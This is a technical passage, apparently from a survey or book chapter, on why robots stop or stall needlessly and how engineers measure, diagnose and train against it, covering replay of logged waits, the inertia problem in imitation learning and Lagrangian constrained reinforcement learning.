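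A robot that reduces idle time and collisions may not finish the task sooner. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested a robot that begins helping before it is sure what its partner wants. In a gift-wrapping task, people spent less time idle and less time in collision when working with this robot than with one that waits until it is sure. Results for total completion time were mixed, because the robot that waits can plan faster movements once it knows the goal.

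### Replaying a wait to see whether it was necessary

To judge whether a wait was necessary, an engineer can replay the person's actual path from the log and calculate whether the robot would have broken the safety constraint by moving.

A robot can break the safety constraint without touching anyone, so checking only for collisions is not enough. Suppose an arm stops one metre from someone who then stands still. The arm would not have hit them at any speed. With the values used earlier, the standard formula allows 0.56 m/s at that distance, so slowing down was justified but stopping was needless. At 0.45 metres the formula requires a stop, so the wait would be justified even if the person never moved.

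The robot may not have seen the person's path, so the engineer can replay each wait twice, first with the best available record of where everyone was and then with only what the robot's sensors detected. If both replays allow movement, the wait was needless. If only the first does, perhaps because a parked van hid an empty pavement, the robot was right to wait, but a better-placed sensor would have saved the time.

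*WAtcher* (2026) uses replay to check a monitor that rejects dangerous action chunks. The test restores the saved state before each proposed chunk, runs the chunk, and compares the result with what happens if the robot holds still. A chunk counts as hazardous if it leads to a harmful event that holding still would have avoided, or if the case is unclear. Counting unclear cases as hazardous may make the monitor's rejections look slightly more justified than they are. Each chunk covers only 0.96 seconds, so some harmful events result from an earlier chunk that had seemed safe.

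Holding still is a reasonable comparison for an arm on a table, but less so for a legged robot, which may fall if it freezes mid-stride (*Physical AI*, 2026).

When there are thousands of waits to review, it helps to start with the worst. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) ranks a robot's decisions by *regret*, which is how much better the best available action would have been, given what the people nearby actually did. People can also label waits from video. For *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), two raters marked the moments when a person working with a robot stood idle but could have moved. Their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters would probably agree less about a robot's waits, because video doesn't show what the robot's sensors detected.

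The main weakness of replay is that the person might have moved differently if the robot had moved. Suppose a robot stops and a pedestrian walks across in front of it. In the replay, a moving robot hits the pedestrian, so the wait seems justified, but the pedestrian may have crossed only because the robot had stopped. Conversely, if sudden braking startles someone into stepping back, the replay shows a clear path and the wait looks needless.

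Trepella and colleagues raise this problem with SocNavBench, a benchmark built on recorded walking paths. It also affects the factory comparison by Kim and colleagues, because the recorded workers were responding to the arm as it moved that day, not as it would have moved under the other safety rules. Short replays reduce the error because people have less time to react. Simulated pedestrians can react throughout a longer run, but only in ways their programmers thought of. The surest check is to run both settings with real people, switching between the settings at random.

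A robot's safety record depends partly on who is around it. The 2023 guidelines report several cases of robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the way without realising it.

### Why an accurate detector can still stop needlessly

The share of a robot's stops labeled needless can mislead as a measure of its performance, because it depends on how common real hazards are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a detector catches 98% of real hazards and stops falsely in 5% of harmless cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 approaches at a busy site with 50 real hazards and 1,000 at a quiet site with 5.

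| | 50 hazards | 5 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Justified stops | 49 | 4.9 |
| Needless stops | 47.5 | 49.75 |
| Missed hazards | 1 | 0.1 |
| Needless share of all stops | 49% | 91% |

The number of needless stops hardly changes with the same detector, but their share rises because the quiet site has fewer hazards to justify a stop. People who work there will see that nine out of ten stops are needless, and they may want to loosen the robot's settings. For just half the stops at the quiet site to be justified, the detector would have to cut its false stops from 5% to about 0.5% of harmless approaches. The number of needless stops per 1,000 harmless approaches is a fairer measure for comparing detectors than the share.

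A stopping rule can catch every danger and still make a robot wait needlessly. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) applied a simple rule to recorded pedestrian paths. The rule uses only a person's sideways distance, so someone directly ahead can trigger a stop from far away. It missed no dangers, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were justified. Robots stood still with nobody inside the danger distance for 22% to 52% of the time.

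The test used exact positions marked by annotators, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. The rule itself had to account for depth. However, the test counts a stop as justified only if someone is already inside the danger distance, which was half a metre in some runs. A robot that needs longer to brake would have been right to make some of the stops counted as needless.

### Why one number is not enough

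A robot that never moves causes no collisions unless someone walks into it. It also has a freezing rate of 100% and a success rate of zero, so any report that includes progress exposes it. The same problem is harder to spot in a combined score. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition in which simulated robots move among people, ranks entries by

0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × SPL + 0.3 × personal space compliance

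SPL is the success rate, reduced when the robot takes a longer path than necessary. Personal space compliance is the share of time steps in which the robot is at least half a metre from everyone. A robot that never moves can score 0.30 out of 1 overall if people stay at least that far away from it.

Waiting can even raise the score. Suppose a robot takes 10 seconds to reach its goal and spends two of them too close to someone, so its compliance is 80%. If it first waits 10 seconds in an empty corner, its compliance rises to 90%, while SPL stays the same because it depends on distance, not time. The needless wait adds 0.03 to the score. Any safety figure averaged over time steps has this flaw, so seconds of violation per run or per metre travelled is a better measure.

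Penalising timeouts discourages waiting but can cause more collisions. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 10 for a collision. At a crowded doorway, pushing through succeeds nine times out of ten and ends in a collision the other time. Pushing is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average and waiting is worth 0, so training favours waiting until time runs out. Zhang and colleagues warn of this effect from large collision penalties. With a penalty of 0.5 for a timeout, waiting is worth −0.5, so the robot pushes through. Timeouts disappear, but one run in ten now ends in a collision, so the change would look like a complete success if only the timeout rate were reported.

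### What a test report should state

There is still no standard set of measures. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) calls current evaluation fragmented, and *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) warns that researchers can bias benchmarks to support the conclusions they want. Even metrics with the same name can have opposite definitions. For personal space compliance, the RoboSense organisers count the time a robot spends more than half a metre from people, whereas the definition printed in the 2023 guidelines counts the part of the path within that distance.

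Those guidelines recommend testing in simulation first to weed out bad policies, then using validated surveys of real people once the robot is reliable. They ask researchers to publish the settings behind each measure and to show the spread of results as well as the average. They also propose a "scenario card" that describes each test situation, such as a robot and a person meeting head-on in a space wide enough to pass, along with what counts as failure. For needless waits in particular, a report should state:

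- the safety constraint, what counts as a violation, and the values of ε, T and the time limit
- how many people were present, how often real hazards arose, and whether the people already knew the robot
- the number of runs, with success, safe success, collisions and timeouts given separately
- the spread of completion times, and whether they include failed runs
- the number and length of stalls, and any time a human partner spent waiting
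- needless stops per 1,000 harmless approaches, and the share of real hazards missed
- how the replay decided which waits were needless, what it assumed about people's reactions, and how many cases remained unclear

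## Finding out why a robot stalls

A count of needless waits shows how much time a robot loses, but not what to fix. Many robots stall because their policy has commanded no movement. In those cases, loosening the safety rule may seem the obvious fix, and is often the easiest change to make, but it adds risk without getting the robot moving.

### Comparing commands with movement

An engineer can get a first idea of why a robot stalled by logging what the policy commanded, what the safety filter passed on, and what the robot did, then comparing the three at the moment the stall began. A safety filter is a layer that checks each action at run time and changes any that would break a safety constraint.

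| Policy's command | After the filter | Robot | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Still | The policy and what it perceives |
| Clear movement | Near zero | Still | The filter and its sensors |
| Clear movement | Unchanged | Still | Motors, brakes, friction or a blocked wheel |
| Clear movement | Unchanged | Moves but gets no closer to its goal | Perception, or the choice of route |
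| Missing for a while | Missing | Still | Delay in computing or sending commands |

If the filter cut the command, replaying the wait shows whether the cut was necessary. Some filters also permanently halt a robot when a safe way past exists, which is a problem with the filter's design.

The threshold for "near zero" should be the smallest command that moves the robot. *STEP* (2026) describes robots whose successive commands differed so little that the motors could not overcome static friction. With a lower threshold, commands too small to move the robot would count as real ones, and the engineer would look for a motor fault that doesn't exist. For the many arms that receive target positions instead of speeds, a command near zero is a target close to the arm's current position.

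Delay looks different in a log because commands are missing. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), an arm running π0.5 paused for about 0.17 seconds at each new action chunk and missed about a tenth of its control steps. Gaps like these come at regular intervals, regardless of what is happening around the robot.

Detecting hardware faults requires a rule for when a stall ends as well as when it begins. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) counts a simulated robot as stuck if it commands movement but hardly moves for 25 steps in a row. The original rule ended the stall only after 30 consecutive steps of movement, so one step without movement after 28 or 29 with it restarted the count, and stalls looked much longer than they were. Requiring movement in 24 of the last 30 steps fixed this.

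Perception errors are harder to spot because they can produce almost any of these patterns. If the camera system mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the policy may command a stop or the filter may impose one. An engineer can test for this by changing one thing in the saved inputs and computing the command again. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) did this with a driving planner in simulation. When they removed the traffic cones behind a construction sign, the planner no longer steered around the obstacle, so it had been reacting to the cones and ignoring the sign. Such edits are easy there because the planner receives a list of objects, but editing a camera image convincingly takes more work.

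### Demonstrations that start with nothing happening

A robot trained by imitation can learn to stand still from its demonstrations. Cowling trained a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds, using up to 200 remote-controlled demonstrations. Each recording began before the operator moved, typically by 2.8 seconds. With Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method that produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. The policy's commands stayed close to the starting position, so the arm was following the policy.

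Cowling then cut the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained. The arm now failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts, and nine of those failures were with models trained on 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 in 110 attempts to 49 in 150.

This is good evidence that the idle openings were the main cause, since the recordings and the training recipe were otherwise the same. The tests took place on different days, but an untrimmed model tested alongside the trimmed ones still failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts. Lighting also had an effect. Most tests took place in about half the light of the recordings, and untrimmed models started in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Two other untrimmed models, retrained with a slightly different procedure, started in 12 of 20 attempts, and Cowling doesn't claim to know why.

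The same recordings did not affect every policy this way. SmolVLA never started in 94 of 200 attempts, but π0.5 and a method called ACT started in all 610 of theirs. Cowling suggests the difference may come from how far ahead each policy predicts. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds of movement, so what it learns at the starting position usually includes the departure. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds, which at the start of most recordings contains no movement. But π0.5 never froze, even though it predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA.

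The explanation seems incomplete even for Diffusion Policy. An idle opening of 2.8 seconds contains 84 frames, and the arm carries out 24 actions before the policy predicts again. In the last 24 of those frames, movement begins within the next 24 actions. If the policy could not tell the idle frames apart and copied the actions that follow them in proportion to how often they occur, it would start moving in more than a quarter of its chunks, usually within a few seconds. It stayed still for the full 30 seconds, so it may have picked up small differences between the early idle frames and the late ones.

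Chance in training also affects stalling. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts. An engineer who tests only one training run could easily conclude that the data is fine, or that the method doesn't work.

### The inertia problem

A robot can also start normally but fail to restart after stopping. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found this in simulated cars that had learned from recorded driving, and called it the inertia problem. The policy received a camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a car that is standing still at one moment, for instance at a red light, is nearly always standing still at the next. The policy can therefore predict the driver's action very well from the speed alone, by not accelerating when the speed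 is zero. Once such a car stops, its zero speed keeps it stopped, even after the light turns green.

A failed run counted as an inertia failure if the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. More hours of ordinary driving add many frames of stationary cars but comparatively few of cars setting off.

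Withholding the speed is a poor fix, because a car needs it to judge how hard to brake or accelerate. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues replaced the speed and previous commands with random numbers, and success in regular traffic fell from 90% to 50%. Removing one such input may also shift the problem to another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its own last velocity command. When that input was withheld, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

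Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the image-processing part of the network to estimate speed, so that it would pick up visual cues such as free road and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to restart, and described the method as "not a final solution".

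In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out that more throttle reduces inertia, where a stopped car fails to start moving again, but makes collisions more likely, so they measured both. Their method compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps only those whose past values help predict the car's future speed, which left two. They report over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. Since both fell, the method seems to improve the trade-off itself, not just accept more collisions in exchange for less inertia. However, their overall score adds the two rates, which gives a stuck car and a crash equal weight.

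Cultrera and colleagues trained a network whose first part learns whether the car should stop for a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and whose second part uses that result to steer, accelerate and brake. Compared with a version without the first part, failures from inertia on empty roads fell from 17% to 1% in familiar weather and from 40% to 8% in new weather. The car also ran fewer red lights, 14% instead of 38% in familiar conditions, so the reduction in stalling didn't come from making it more likely to move in every situation. The method needs training data that labels the reason for each stop. A simulator provides these labels automatically, but they are missing from recordings of real cars.

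Some of the remaining stalls had a different cause. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 runs in which the car stayed stopped at a green light. They compared the part of the image the network focused on with the most similar parts of its training images. In 56% of cases the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% a pedestrian crossing. The network had probably misread the scene in these runs, so a better way of handling speed would not have prevented the stalls, even though they looked like the inertia problem.

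Other developers have accepted the fault and patched its effects. In *TransFuser* (2022), a simulated car that hasn't moved for 55 seconds, longer than a red light should last, creeps forward for 1.5 seconds at a target speed of 4 metres per second. A laser scanner cancels the creep if it detects anything in a small area in front. This will get most stuck cars moving, but they could hold up traffic for almost a minute first.

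Later work has greatly reduced inertia in particular simulated cars but has not solved the general problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review this family of faults, in which a policy learns a shortcut from its own speed or past actions. They conclude that each case has needed either its own remedy or the general but demanding one of asking an expert for the right action as the robot runs. No one has shown that a remedy for one case works in another.

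### A worked diagnosis

The following log is invented. A hospital delivery trolley has learned to drive from recordings of people steering it. Its policy receives a camera image and the current speed, and a safety filter stops it whenever someone is within 1.2 metres. Staff complain that it "gets scared of people" and stands still in the corridor for half a minute.

| Time | Nearest person | Policy's command | After the filter | Measured speed |
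|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.1 m | 0.58 m/s | 0 | 0.35 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.9 m | 0.02 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 7 s | 1.3 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0 |
| 30 s | Nobody in view | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0 |

At 32 seconds a nurse gives the trolley a push, and it drives off normally.

At 2 seconds the policy was still commanding 0.58 m/s, which shows that the filter started the stop. The filter stopped intervening at 7 seconds, when the person had moved out of range. For the other 25 seconds the filter allowed the trolley to move, but the policy commanded 0.02 m/s, which is too little to turn the wheels. Classifying stalls by how they began would attribute all 30 seconds to the filter.

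The push is a clue, since it gave the trolley some speed. To check, the engineer takes the inputs saved at 30 seconds, changes only the speed reading from 0 to 0.60 m/s, and runs the policy again. If it now commands 0.57 m/s, the trolley has the inertia problem. If the command stays at 0.02, the cause is more likely to be in the image, perhaps a poster of a smiling doctor. (This test works best with a policy that uses a single image. One that also uses earlier images would receive a speed that contradicts them.)

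If the hospital had instead shortened the stopping distance to 0.8 metres, the trolley would not have stopped, because the person came no closer than 0.9 metres. This stall would have disappeared from the log, making the change look successful. But the trolley would still freeze after all its other stops, including those at doors and lifts, and it would pass closer to people. Loosening the rule wouldn't even appear to help an arm that never starts, because the filter has no movement to allow.

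### Pauses that mark difficult moments

People often slow down or stop just before a difficult movement, such as closing a gripper on a glass. Chen and colleagues, whose rule for detecting stalls appeared earlier, found that policies trained on recordings of this behavior often stop at the same points and don't continue. Their measurements suggest that a stalled policy repeats almost the same ineffective action rather than switching between different ones, because its commands varied only about a sixth as much during idling as at other times.

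They used the pauses as a signal instead of removing them. When the robot idles, their method briefly sends it back towards its starting position, then lets the policy continue. The policy now receives slightly different input and may produce a better action. The method needs no retraining. Over nine simulated two-arm tasks, with 1,000 trials each, it raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average and by almost 10 on a task with fruit and a bowl. It helped less on insertion tasks, where objects often ended up in positions unlike anything in the training data.

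When a real three-fingered hand inserted connectors, its success rate rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the connector. With 20 trials per method, 15 points is only three extra successes, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. The policy had learned from a simulated expert that never paused, so trimming pauses from the data could not have prevented its idling. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to differences between the simulation and the real world.

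After 5,000 runs per task, further training on 250 runs with disturbances improved the policy, whereas another 250 ordinary runs hardly improved it. Training the policy to make the actions that led to idling in failed runs less likely added about 3 points over only imitating the successful runs.

An idling detector reacts whenever the robot is still, whatever the reason. If an arm has stopped because someone's hand is in the way, a disturbance adds an unplanned movement near that hand. Anyone using the method around people should at least send the disturbance through the safety filter, and should switch the disturbance off while the filter is holding the robot back. Waiting longer before reacting also helps. *WayFinder* (2026), which detects stalls in robot navigation, reports that a longer observation window reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real stalls.

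### What trimming pauses can remove

Some pauses in the training data are worthless and can be deleted, though Cowling's result doesn't justify deleting every still frame. *MoMaGen* (2025) removes any stretch of five time steps in which no joint moves appreciably. Its operators hesitated before grasping because depth is hard to judge when controlling a simulated robot.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar, deleting small movements and letting the robot carry out more actions before using a new camera image. Idling fell from 84.9% of failures to 3.5%, but the success rate often fell too, even after much tuning. They suspect that the deleted movements were the ones that needed precision. Because they made both changes at once, some of the loss may have come from the robot using fewer camera images.

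Trimming may also remove caution. If a demonstrator holds a cup above a tray until a colleague's hand is out of the way, a rule based only on the robot's joint movement deletes the frames that show the hand on the tray and the arm holding still. The policy then has no example of waiting for a hand. *SCAP* (2026) uses this kind of rule and removes still moments anywhere in a recording, including those around the opening and closing of the gripper. Its tasks involve stacking toy blocks, so there was little caution to remove. *CogACT2* (2026) is more selective because it also compares camera images to decide whether a moment is static, and it protects key events. It would probably keep the pause if the hand were moving across the tray, but might not if the hand were resting there.

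Some evidence suggests that today's VLAs are poor at holding still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six of them an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Jang and colleagues point out that some developers remove steps where the robot is still from the training data, and that every recording shows someone carrying out an instruction, so the data contain no examples of staying put. They did not test whether keeping the pauses would have helped, and a pause during a task is not quite an example of not starting one.

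Restoring examples of stillness to the training data only partly solved the problem. Jang and colleagues retrained one model with about 15% of the training samples pairing a meaningless instruction with holding still. When later given such instructions, the model never completed a task, but the arm reliably stayed in place in only one of three training runs. The model also still started moving when asked to do something impossible.

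It therefore seems sensible to cut the idle opening of each recording, since the operator has not started the task, and to keep pauses within the task until someone has checked why they occurred.

### When the robot lacks the next step

Some robots can do each step of a longer task by itself but stall between steps. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated kitchens with two policies that succeeded in 79.2% and 86.2% of single-skill tasks. They counted a robot as stalled when it had made no progress on any part of the task for 320 time steps. They saved 500 stalled states from failed runs and restarted the simulation several times from each one. With the original instruction, the robot made no further progress in the next 320 time steps in 97% of these restarts.

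They then replaced the instruction with the next step alone. A robot told to put a croissant in a pan and turn on the stove might receive only "turn on the front right burner". This made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task. Paraphrasing the original instruction had almost no effect, and naming the wrong step made success less likely than keeping the original instruction. The improvement therefore came from the content of the new instruction rather than the change in wording.

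The 4.6-fold increase was a gain of only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Roughly 87% of continuations still did not complete the next part within 320 steps, so lacking the next step can't be the whole explanation for these stalls. The 97% figure also comes only from runs that ended in failure, which leaves out any stalled robots that recovered and finished, so the recovery rate across all stalls is probably somewhat higher.

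For regular use, Tao and colleagues had a vision-language model act as the coach, looking at the camera images and choosing the next step from a list prepared for each task. They kept the successful runs, replaced the coach's instructions with the original one, and trained one of the policies on the result. The policy then completed 56.8% of long tasks in new kitchens without the coach, up from 47.4%. With a coach that read a text description of the scene instead of images, the figure was 59.3%. Training on the same amount of extra human demonstrations gave 49.4%, and training on the policy's own successes gave 51.9%.

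Leaving the coach on during the task lowered success to 41.9%. It rescued some runs that would have failed but interrupted others that were going well. Tao and colleagues consulted it at every action chunk, whether or not the robot had stalled. Consulting it only after a stall might avoid some of that harm, but they did not report testing this.

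## Training a policy under a safety constraint

A robot can also stand still because of how its policy was trained. In reinforcement learning, an engineer can set a penalty for unsafe behaviour that counts against the reward for doing the task. The robot takes risks if the penalty is too low, and waits even when the way is clear if it is too high.

### The constrained problem and its price

At each time step t, the robot receives a reward r_t and a safety cost c_t. The cost might be 1 when the robot comes too close to someone and 0 otherwise. A CMDP adds up both over a run of the policy π:

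J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]  and  J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t]

E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ at 0.99, a violation 300 steps into a run counts about 5% as much as one at the start. The aim is to maximize J_r while keeping J_c within the budget d.

The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a price λ per unit of cost:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]

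Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy as though each unit of safety cost took λ off the reward, then measures the new policy's cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises while the robot's safety cost exceeds its budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method requires few changes to existing training code. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the policy's average. Constrained training first subtracts λ times the action's extra safety cost from that difference in reward.

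### Why training can swing between crossing and waiting

In the crossing example, each crossing earned 1 at a risk of 0.05, and the budget was 0.02. If the robot crosses a share p of the time, training maximises

p − λ(0.05p − 0.02) = p(1 − 0.05λ) + 0.02λ

When λ is below 20, the bracket is positive and the best policy is to always cross; when λ is above 20, the best policy is to always wait. At exactly 20, every crossing rate scores the same, so even the correct value of λ doesn't lead the robot to settle on 40%, the rate that uses up the budget.

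Suppose λ starts at 0.5, η is 100, and training finds the best policy for each price before adjusting it. Always crossing exceeds the budget by 0.03, which raises λ by 3. Always waiting leaves 0.02 unspent, which lowers λ by 2. After seven rounds of crossing, λ reaches 21.5, and training then repeats these five rounds forever:

| λ | Best policy | Measured risk | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | Always wait | 0 | 19.5 |
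| 19.5 | Always cross | 0.05 | 22.5 |
| 22.5 | Always wait | 0 | 20.5 |
| 20.5 | Always wait | 0 | 18.5 |
| 18.5 | Always cross | 0.05 | 21.5 |

The robot crosses in two rounds out of five, which is the correct rate of 40%, but each policy in the cycle either always crosses or never does. An engineer who stops training and saves the result gets one or the other, depending on the round. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 20, but the individual policies still always cross or never cross.

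Real training changes the policy a little at a time, so the crossing rate drifts up and down instead of jumping. It still may not settle, because λ lags behind the cost and the policy lags behind λ. The measured cost is also noisy. At a risk of 0.02, a batch of 100 arrivals contains two violations on average, but fairly often has none, or four or more. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of instability a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

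Several remedies come from control engineering. The basic update sets the penalty weight using only accumulated past overruns. To make the weight react sooner, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 adding one term for the size of the current overrun and another for how fast the cost is changing, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

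Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation. In the crossing example, this fixes the problem almost immediately. Suppose λ is 19 and, with the added term, the penalty for each additional unit of risk is 19 + 1,000 × (0.05p − 0.02). The robot gains by crossing more often until this penalty reaches 20, which happens at p = 42%. The next update raises λ to 20, and the crossing rate settles at 40%.

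The robot still has to choose at random whether to cross. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy in a CMDP may need to randomise in as many states as there are constraints. The robot with the sensor fits this result, as it has one constraint and randomises only in the risky cases.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that in some problems no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the best policy. They instead give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ while the robot runs. The crossing robot would then roughly follow the cycle in the table. It would keep to its budget, but a pedestrian would see it wait even with nobody in front of it, because of what happened at earlier arrivals.

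### Where an average budget lets risk build up

The robot with the sensor kept to its average budget while taking a high risk with some people, and these can be the same people every time. Suppose a hospital trolley crosses people's paths 100 times a day. Of these crossings, 90 are in staff corridors and carry no risk, and 10 are outside a ward where patients use walking frames and carry a risk of 0.2 each. The average risk is 0.02, which is within the budget, but the patients bear all of it. Training may well produce this pattern by itself, because it favours taking risks where they save the most time, and waiting for slow walkers takes the longest.

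The hospital could give the ward its own budget, with its own multiplier. The trolley would then have to drive safely there no matter how safely it drove elsewhere. But each multiplier would depend on fewer crossings, so its cost estimate would be noisier.

In the extreme case, every state has its own multiplier, which a neural network has to predict. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a network can wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards and that it makes the oscillation worse. A trolley trained this way might avoid an empty stretch of corridor because it is next to a busy one. The paper's method uses a quadratic penalty like the one above to stabilise the network.

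### Fixed penalties, masks and constrained updates

The simplest alternative is to use a fixed penalty. In the crossing example, raising the penalty from 19 to 21 changes the robot from always crossing to never crossing. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) argue in *Safe Explicable Policy Search* that such weights are hard to set and that results can be very sensitive to them. Combining several aims in a single score also lets a robot make up for doing poorly on one by doing well on another.

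They wanted a robot that behaves as its users expect, and they kept it useful by adding a separate constraint that required a minimum task reward. The same kind of constraint could also guard against needless waiting. An engineer could require the crossing robot to cross at least half the time while keeping its risk within 0.02. Without the sensor, no policy can do both, so the engineer knows to improve the sensing instead of trying more weights.

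*Action masking* sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy chooses. In the crossing example, a mask has the same effect as the limit on each crossing, so the robot without the sensor never moves. Masking doesn't use a penalty weight, which would need tuning and could oscillate. But someone has to know beforehand which actions are unsafe, and a mask that is too broad causes needless waits that more training can't remove, because the robot never tries the forbidden actions. Masking is easiest when the robot picks from a short list of actions, such as "move forward" or "turn left". It protects people after training only if the mask stays on.

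*Constrained policy optimisation* applies the budget at every update. It uses recent runs to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within d. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the estimates hold only near the current policy. If the robot crosses 20% of the time and an update can add ten percentage points, it goes to 30%, then 40%, and stays there. Hanni and colleagues chose this method because it is designed to keep the robot safe during training as well as afterwards. The estimates can still be wrong. The standard solution also handles only one constraint, so they had to work out the solution for two.

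### Training a household robot on staged hazards

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied Lagrangian training to a VLA. The simulated robot, a wheeled base with an arm, had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both. Its policy had already learned the tasks by imitation.

The scenes used to provoke unsafe behaviour drew on 150,000 computer-generated interiors and a library of 800,000 object models. Five hazards were looked for: tight corners where the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding, obstacles that have just left its view, fragile items crowded together, precariously balanced objects such as a knife on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

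Each violation adds a cost of 1. A collision counts as a corner violation if the robot can reach only a small part of the floor around it, and as a blind-spot violation if the object is missing from the current image but appeared in recent ones. For hazards that develop over several steps, only the last step carries the cost, which gives little information about which action led to the violation. Bumping into a wall in a corner carries the same cost as touching a stove. Zhang and colleagues kept the costs equal for simplicity and suggest weighting them by severity in real use.

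The budget was set at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, a policy trained only for task success, had settled. In the object-finding task, this allowed about 2.3 violations per run, compared with FLaRe's 11.6. Training then alternated between updating the policy and updating λ for 15 million steps, or 25 million for the combined task. In object finding, the cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps and stayed there, so the swings in the crossing example are not inevitable. Two variants designed to damp such swings, similar to those described above, brought no consistent improvement.

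The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick one up | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The paper's headline figure, a cost reduction of 83.58%, compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which was not trained to avoid hazards. The policy trained with a fixed penalty is a fairer baseline. SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks is about 66% lower than that policy's, and its success rate is higher in each task. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, and none of the resulting policies that stayed within the cost limit matched SafeVLA's success rate.

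Success rose by about three percentage points over FLaRe while violations fell, probably because collisions interfere with the task. Safety and progress hardly conflicted here, though success fell slightly when Zhang and colleagues halved the limit on safety cost to 10% of FLaRe's. None of the five hazards involves a person walking past, so the robot never had to decide whether to wait for one.

They report neither completion times nor stalls, but two of their other results are relevant to waiting. Unproductive movements such as spinning and rocking had a cost of 0.24 per run, compared with 5.36 for FLaRe, although training had not penalised them specifically. When the task was impossible, the robot explored for a while and then often nearly stopped, averaging 2.2 violations per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Stopping makes sense when a task is impossible, but if the robot also gives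 up on difficult tasks, it is stalling, and success rates alone can't show how often that happens.

The staged hazards seem to matter, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. A policy trained in single rooms without staged hazards averaged 5.0 violations in object finding and succeeded in 64.5% of runs. Training in single rooms also gave the robot less practice at moving through a home, which may explain much of the lower success.

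Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot. They published videos of the robot avoiding obstacles but no success rates or costs. Separate software first turned the camera images into object positions, so the demonstration is weak evidence that a policy can work from images alone.

### Learning which states can still be kept safe

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) argues that a penalty applied throughout training makes a policy too cautious overall. The paper uses *reachability*, a method from control theory that identifies the states from which a robot can still stay safe.

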